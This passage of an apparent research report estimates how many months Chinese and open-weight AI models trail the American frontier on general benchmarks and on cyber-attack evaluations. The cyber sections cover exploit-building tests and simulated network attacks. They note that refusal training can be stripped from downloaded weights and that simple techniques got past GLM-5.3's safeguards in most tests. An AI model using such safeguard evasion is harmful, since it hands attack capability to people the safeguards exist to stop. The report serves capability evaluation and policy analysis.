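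*Anthropic CEO* objected that the October 2024 version of Claude, not the June version, had the clear advantage in coding. DeepSeek's tests show the October version ahead of V3 on SWE-bench Verified. The American model that V3 failed to match in coding had therefore been released only two months earlier. This weakens the comparison of the models' ages but not the argument about cost.

### The case that reasoning was easy to copy early on

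Amodei considered R1 less impressive than V3. Companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and were spending so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, any developer with a strong base model could therefore produce a good reasoning model. He expected this period to end quickly as the leading developers spent more.

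DeepSeek's method was simple. To train R1-Zero, it had the model write 16 answers to each question and used fixed rules to check whether each was correct and properly formatted. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This method required no human-written solutions and no second model to judge the answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Going from V3 to R1 took 5 per cent as many chip hours as training V3.

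Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1. Zvi's *On DeepSeek's r1* found the technique simple, but quoted another reader's complaint that the R1 paper says almost nothing about the tasks DeepSeek trained on. A follower could easily copy the algorithm but still had to build the training tasks.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from the leader's models. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added any on purpose.

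Amodei may also have understated the importance of the result. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the large laboratories already knew that a model could learn to reason without human examples, as R1-Zero had. If they did not, DeepSeek had made an original discovery.

### What happened in 2025

DeepSeek's next models should have stayed within weeks of the frontier or passed it if the lead had nearly disappeared, but the lag should have grown again if DeepSeek had benefited from a brief opportunity with R1. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, except for o1-mini and o1. It gives two lags for each DeepSeek model. The shorter is measured from the first American record holder that scored above the DeepSeek model, and the longer from the last record holder that scored below it.

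| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | Points behind the best American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 to 4.3 months |
| R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 to 8.5 months |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 138.5 | 11.5 | 8.1 to 11.3 months |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 to 8.0 months |

The lag grew by either measure. The May figure is the least certain, because the updated R1 scored within a point of o1. If it was actually slightly better than o1, its lag was only 1.9 to 5.3 months. V3.1 scored lower than the original R1, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 135 to 143, so the two may have been equally good.

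American developers pulled ahead almost at once. OpenAI's small o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 1.7 points higher. Some of the later growth in the lag came only from the public release of o3, whose lead OpenAI had already announced, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then extended that lead.

In July 2025, another Chinese developer, Alibaba, released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B that scored 145.3, higher than any DeepSeek model in the table. It was less than four months behind the American frontier, so China's overall lag, as distinct from DeepSeek's, had grown little, if at all, by then. The lag grew in the following months, when new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored no higher than about 145 while the American record rose to 154.

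The claim that Chinese models had caught up and might soon lead therefore proved wrong within the year. Amodei's prediction about reasoning models was more accurate, but the growing lag does not prove his explanation, because a shortage of chips could also have caused it.

His view that V3's low cost was nothing unusual is harder to test. He expected American companies to achieve similar savings soon, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 139.6 with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It roughly matched R1's score with slightly more compute, six and a half months after R1's release. In January 2025, Epoch AI had guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American laboratories in software efficiency. The OpenAI model's result shows no sign of that lag, but a company has little reason to put its best methods into a model it gives away.

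## Chinese developers since R1

After R1, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each had the best Chinese model at some point. Estimates published in 2026 of how far the best Chinese model trailed the American frontier ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

### Epoch AI's average of seven months

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14, using data up to December 2025. For each day, it measures the time since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, with a tolerance of one ECI point. It excludes the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely at the frontier when the data began.

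Taken literally, this rule would put R1 only 1.1 months behind, well below the published minimum, because o1-mini, which is weaker than R1, held the record until OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. The published range makes sense if Epoch AI counted from the release of the last American record holder that was no better than the Chinese model. By that count, R1 is 4.3 months behind o1-mini, and DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level, is almost 14 months behind GPT-4. Since no Chinese model had reached GPT-4's level before May 2024, the average "since 2023" seems to cover only the days from that month on.

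The table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 and lists the releases from July 2025 to July 2026 that raised the Chinese record by at least one point. The shorter lag is measured from the first American record holder with a higher score, and the longer lag from the last one with a lower score.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 months |
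| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 to 9.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 to 6.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

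Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM-5.1 came out a week apart, and GLM-5.1 scored only 1.5 points higher, but its lag is more than three months shorter. The highest American score had barely risen between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so a slightly higher score was enough to shorten the lag by that much.

### CAISI's evaluations

The American government's CAISI has tested several of the same developers' models with its own benchmarks. In September 2025, CAISI compared R1, its May update and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models.

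In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 56.2 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.8 for V3.1 and 66.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 Thinking came out five and a half months after Opus 4 and still scored lower, so its lag on that benchmark was longer than five and a half months. But it beat Opus 4 on all three specialised tests in mathematics and science, and beat GPT-5 on one of them.

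Neither evaluation gave a lag in months, but the next one did. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains in April 2026, and concluded on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to plot the trends of American and Chinese models over time.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
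|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
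| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Combined score** | | **1,260** | **999** | **800** |

CAISI calls two of these benchmarks held-out: PortBench, its own unpublished test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, and the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2.

The combined score comes from the simplest version of item response theory, with each domain weighted equally. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

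CAISI arrived at its eight-month estimate by comparing V4 Pro with earlier American models, not with GPT-5.5, which came out a day before it. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in eight and a half months, which would mean that its odds of success tripled about every four months.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. CAISI read them as placing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the six tests in science, mathematics and ordinary software repair, and lost by at most 5 points on the other two. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three tests, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, so most of the lag beyond two months comes from those three.

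### Is eight months a fair figure?

Nobody outside CAISI can check the whole result, because CAISI does not publish PortBench's questions and only a few testers have access to ARC-AGI-2's. CAISI is also part of the US government, which treats China as a rival. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to declare that "American AI dominates".

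CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation less likely. Committing in advance would prevent CAISI from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have favoured kinds of task at which American models were already known to be strong.

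The estimated lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If each domain had equal weight, and each benchmark had equal weight within its domain, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst would have half the total weight in the nine-benchmark set, and three mathematics tests together would have only a fifth. There is a good case for this weighting, since every model in the table scored at least 90 per cent in mathematics, which leaves little room to tell them apart. But putting most of the weight on science and mathematics would give a shorter lag from the same data.

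The ECI, which is independent of CAISI and uses a different set of benchmarks, suggests that CAISI was not unfair to V4 Pro. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, just below GPT-5. That puts it 8.5 months behind GPT-5 and 10.4 months behind o3-pro, the most recent record holder that it outscores.

But China had a better model than V4 Pro in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost 2 points higher on the ECI and was 5.0 to 6.4 months behind by the same two counts. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which does not make it the best in China, but it also wrote that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. That eight-month figure fits DeepSeek well but is probably too high for China as a whole.

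In the same month, Epoch AI estimated a four-month gap for open-weight models. The choice of follower also explains part of the difference from that estimate, and Epoch AI's lenient treatment of near-ties explains most of the rest.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks. According to the article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged the U.S. by six to eight months.

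The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also suggested a short lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a score of 57, which falls between Claude Opus 4.8 (56 points, then 49 days old) and Claude Fable 5 (60 points, then 37 days old). scaling01 therefore estimated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind, with a range of 1.2 to 1.6. Fitting curves to all the American and Chinese record holders gave a longer lag of 2.9 months.

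scaling01 does not accept this index as a measure of general capability, because tests of agents and short programming jobs make up 58 per cent of it. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant. Vision and agent tests accounted for 24 of them, and none covered long documents or serious mathematics.

Kimi K3's results were very uneven. In the front-end ranking it had 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder, but it solved about 39 per cent of the problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with close to 90 per cent for some American models. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found it well below the best models in cyber capability. Keeping test questions secret does not explain the pattern, because Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work. It took nearly an hour per task there on average and cost more to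 run than Opus 4.8.

For a broader measure, scaling01 used the first results to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score was between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The central estimate was 5.3 months because the score was so close to that of GPT-5.3 Codex.

Epoch AI has since published a score of 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7) for Kimi K3. It still falls between the same two models, so the range does not change, but it is now almost halfway between them, which lowers the central estimate to 4.9 months. Part of the 1.8-point rise probably reflects a shift of the whole scale, since Fable 5's score also rose, from the 160 that scaling01 gave in July to 162.5 in the September edition.

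Opinions differed on whether Kimi K3 had departed from the earlier trend. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* noted that the preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. The new score may put the model slightly above the line, but not by enough to show that Chinese progress had accelerated.

scaling01's forecasts also depend on the index. On the Intelligence Index, the Chinese curve would overtake the American one in late 2027. On the ECI, the two lines never cross. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, almost the same as OpenAI's 14.3, and companies improving at the same speed stay equally far apart.

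scaling01's central forecasts for matching Claude Mythos Preview, counted from its restricted release on 7 April 2026, range from about 9 to 11 months:

- Moonshot's own trend reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months (90 per cent band: 7.1 to 10.6).
- Z.ai's trend, which is steeper but less certain, reaches it on 31 December, after 8.8 months (6.6 to 12.5).
- The trend of all Chinese record holders reaches it in March 2027, after 11 months.

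Kimi K3's revised score barely affects the Moonshot forecast. If Mythos Preview is still one point above Fable 5, it would score about 163.5 on the September scale. Starting from Kimi K3's 157.3 and gaining 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would reach that score in the last week of December.

The company may already have done so on another scale. In Raschka's data from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than Fable 5, which is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview and slightly ahead of the forecast. But Artificial Analysis had rated Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier than the ECI did, so the result does not confirm that the forecast for the ECI was too slow.

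### How a 3 per cent gap can last for months

On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind US models. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

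Progress usually slows near the top of a test, so a gap of 2.3 points could represent several months of progress. The percentage difference also looks smaller because it compares marks gained rather than marks lost. If the scores are read as percentages of the available marks, V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 per cent and the Anthropic model lost 16.6 per cent, so the Chinese model lost 14 per cent more marks. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

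Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". It puts the gap at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

Arena calculates its points much as chess federations rate players, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those differences unchanged, but the percentage gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 per cent of the time.

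In Stanford's data, the top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, corresponds roughly to a lag of just over five months. This is consistent with the lags of five to seven months that the ECI showed for Chinese models around that time.

A high Arena rating may partly reflect a developer's efforts to adapt its model to the site. Stanford HAI cites research which found that developers can privately swap versions of a model, and that training on Arena conversations improves results on Arena-style tests.

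In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 18-point gap cannot be compared with the 3-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in July. The American model was new, but Artificial Analysis had also changed how it calculates the index. It had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, and nobody has suggested that its successor was 10 points less capable.

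The same article's headline forecasts that Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and expects the lag to reach nine months if Chinese developers can no longer distil American models. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI lists an October estimate of a lag that long under cyber capability, so the article may have presented a cyber result as a general one.

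### Whether the lag has changed since 2023

Applying Epoch AI's apparent rule to its September 2026 scores gives an average daily lag of 6.3 months for 2025 and 7.5 months for January to July 2026. Counting from the first better American model and ignoring the one-point tolerance gives 4.9 and 6.4 months. The lag grew by more than a month on both counts, mainly because R1 kept it short in early 2025 and no Chinese model made a large gain the following winter. Kimi K3 then shortened it again, so the ECI gives little reason to think the lag has permanently grown or shrunk since R1.

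The lag was probably longer before R1, but how much it fell is uncertain. By the same rule, it averaged 10.6 months from June to December 2024. Most of that average comes from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which the rule matches with GPT-4, giving it a lag of 14.8 months at release. If Qwen2-72B had scored 0.2 points higher, the rule would have matched it with Claude 3 Opus, and its lag would have been 3.3 months.

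Arena gives a clearer picture of the early period. Chinese models caught up quickly on it until R1 and then lost a little ground. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, when the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By February 2025, R1 was 5 points behind o1. The 39-point gap in March 2026 was larger, but still far smaller than in 2023.

Bloomberg Intelligence found that the score gap on LiveBench shrank from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October. These figures cover less than a year. They also depend heavily on a single DeepSeek model, which the analyst Robert Lea acknowledged by warning that such rankings shift.

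The gap on the Intelligence Index shows no consistent trend over 2026. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives GLM-5 a score of 50 in February, 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. Its successor, GLM-5.2, scored 51 in June, 5 points behind Opus 4.8 and 9 behind Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. In July, Kimi K3 reduced the gap to 3 points. The index went from ten tests to nine between February and June, before the larger change in the autumn.

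CAISI has published only one overall estimate of the lag in months, so its work cannot show a trend. Its two 2025 evaluations used different benchmarks from its 2026 evaluation, so any difference in scores between the two years would mostly reflect the change in benchmarks.

### Rented chips and distillation in late 2026

The Chinese position became less secure on 19 November 2026, when a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

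Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it could not replace lost foreign capacity inside China. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it lost all its foreign capacity, it expected the usual six months between major models to become a year or more. In that case, Kimi K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027.

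Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead, and the larger model may be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. All the accounts of delays come from unnamed sources. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, and another said that Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

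The rule cannot have caused the gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot released its model two weeks before the rule took effect. The tighter defences against distillation may have contributed, since they were already slowing development.

Longer waits between releases would lengthen the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot is always five months behind when it releases a major model. With six months between releases, its backward-looking gap climbs from 5 to 11 months before the next model arrives, and averages 8. With a year between releases, it climbs to 17 months and averages 11. Minor updates and other Chinese developers' models would come out during the wait, so the average national lag would grow by less than three months, unless those developers lost their chips too.

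On 3 December, the lag on the Progress Index was still only 93 days by Raschka's count. If the restrictions work as Moonshot fears, their effect should start to show in the first half of 2027, when Kimi K4 would otherwise be due.

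## The cyber lag of open-weight models

A model's general score poorly predicts how well it can attack computer systems. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier on the ECI but did far worse in cyber tests. In contrast, an American assessment placed GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than overall.

Evaluators also measure cyber capability separately because publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that training.

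The cyber lag is the time defenders have before a capability becomes available without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview partly to give defenders this head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

### Short tasks and simulated attacks

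In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI used two kinds of test:

- The short tasks each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or analysing a program without its source code. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit people with technical training but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
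- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar result and counted the months between the two releases. The table gives the lags in AISI's data, calculated from exact release dates where the models matched.

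| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The short-task matches seem fairly robust. They stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty.

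The headline range of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro could lag by well over 7 months on The Last Ones, because it did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lags of 4 to 5 months on short tasks are shorter, but GLM-5.2's lag of 6.7 months on The Last Ones falls within the earlier range. The evidence that open models are catching up therefore comes mainly from the short tasks, and it depends on only two recent models and on older evaluations that AISI did not publish.

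Giving every model the same number of tokens ignores price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On tasks where repeated attempts help, a comparison at equal cost would give a shorter lag.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

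CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber capability with that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same lag of 4.3 months. It matched GLM-5.2's overall capability with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which gives a lag of about six months.

The agreement with AISI is useful because CAISI used different tests. CAISI fitted a separate cyber score to two current benchmarks and two older ones, using the same simple version of item response theory as for its overall score. The current benchmarks were CTF-Archive, a set of difficult security puzzles, and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws and gives partial credit.

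| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent on CTF-Archive in CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored 7 points lower, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two models may be equally good.

These scores also show that a lag of only four months can accompany a large gap in capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, and its ExploitBench score was well under half that of Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps.

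### The joint test of Kimi K3

In late July, the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws with a full exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

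A full exploit here means one that lets the attacker run any code on the target, the most serious outcome the benchmark records.

The assessment gave no lag in months, and any estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The first model to complete it, Mythos Preview, was released to partners 3.3 months before Kimi K3's launch. Measured by first completion, Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 had been. But it was less reliable than the best American models, which completed the range in six or seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is also weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

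UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, so its combined cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in these results and 21 per cent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, a larger difference than the published error would normally produce.

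The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the model's uneven skills. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained little advanced cyber work, because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has shown it to be true. Putting less effort into cyber training would produce much the same pattern.

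### Different lags for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's cyber capability. Three organisations have since compared GLM-5.3 with closed models.

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures the lag using Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber capability. The highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

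CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was shorter. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic's own tests suggest a similar lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. If the models are equally capable, the lag is 4.2 months to GLM-5.3's announcement and about 4.7 months to the release of its weights.

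Part of the disagreement may come from the date used to calculate the lag. Six to seven months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights was early 2026, around the time of Opus 4.6. Six to seven months before 16 October, when Epoch AI published its finding, was a period that includes the launch of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI and Anthropic could therefore have matched GLM-5.3 to the same model and reported lags almost two months apart.

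If Epoch AI counted from the release, the two results conflict. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 difficult tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. This suggests GLM-5.3 had passed Opus 4.6, at least on the hardest tasks, though four successes are too few to be sure. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that the model's release is dangerous, so the independent estimates deserve more weight.

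### Why longer attacks give longer lags

Both models in AISI's July analysis had longer lags on The Last Ones than on short tasks. One apparent explanation is that mistakes accumulate. If an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes the attack 72 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes it 19 per cent of the time.

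This explains a larger score gap but not a longer lag, because two models that are equally reliable at each step perform equally well however many steps a task has. If this were the only factor, GLM-5.2 would have matched Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones too.

A long attack can, however, reveal differences too small to see on short tasks. Two models that succeed at 98 and 97 per cent of steps would look alike on a 70-task test, but they would complete the 32-step attack 52 and 38 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 may have been slightly worse than Opus 4.6 all along, in which case the estimated lag of 4.3 months was too short.

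Long attacks also require a model to make a plan and carry it through, which short tasks hardly test. An open model may match a closed one in individual skills but be worse at this. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from too little cyber skill or from difficulty in sustaining a long task. AISI has few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks, although results on its other ranges were broadly similar.

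Other tests show the same weakness. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in a test by the security company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In software engineering, GLM-5.2 was about 4 points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but about 18 points below on PortBench, which requires translating a whole software tool. Some of that difference may be because PortBench is unpublished.

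The evidence that difficulty alone lengthens the lag is weaker. GLM-5.2's lag did not grow with difficulty on AISI's short tasks, though only eight of them were at expert level. Building a full exploit is so hard that every follower scores zero until one succeeds, and the length of the lag is unknown until then. Open models seemed far from succeeding in July, when GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had built no full exploits. If Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, as Anthropic says, then GLM-5.3 ended that lag after less than five months, about as long as the lags on short tasks.

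### Testing with the safeguards off

CAISI and the joint Kimi K3 assessment both turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for their capability tests. These filters surround a closed model and block dangerous requests. With them on, a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had stopped it, so turning them off is the right choice for measuring how far behind a follower is in capability.

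But the American companies' customers cannot use the models in this form, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets all the capability that evaluators measured. For a person without special access, the best open model may therefore be more useful for an attack than the best closed one, even though it is months behind in capability. However, anyone who bypasses a closed model's safeguards gets the leader's capability with no lag.

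The tests left in place any refusals that developers had trained into the models. CAISI did not test open models with this training removed, so it could have underestimated what those versions can do. The refusals made little difference in practice. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never got past those of Claude models.

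The measured lag may also be slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its test setup to get the best performance from each open model. Attackers who have the weights can spend as long as they like tuning their own setups.

### The next capability to spread

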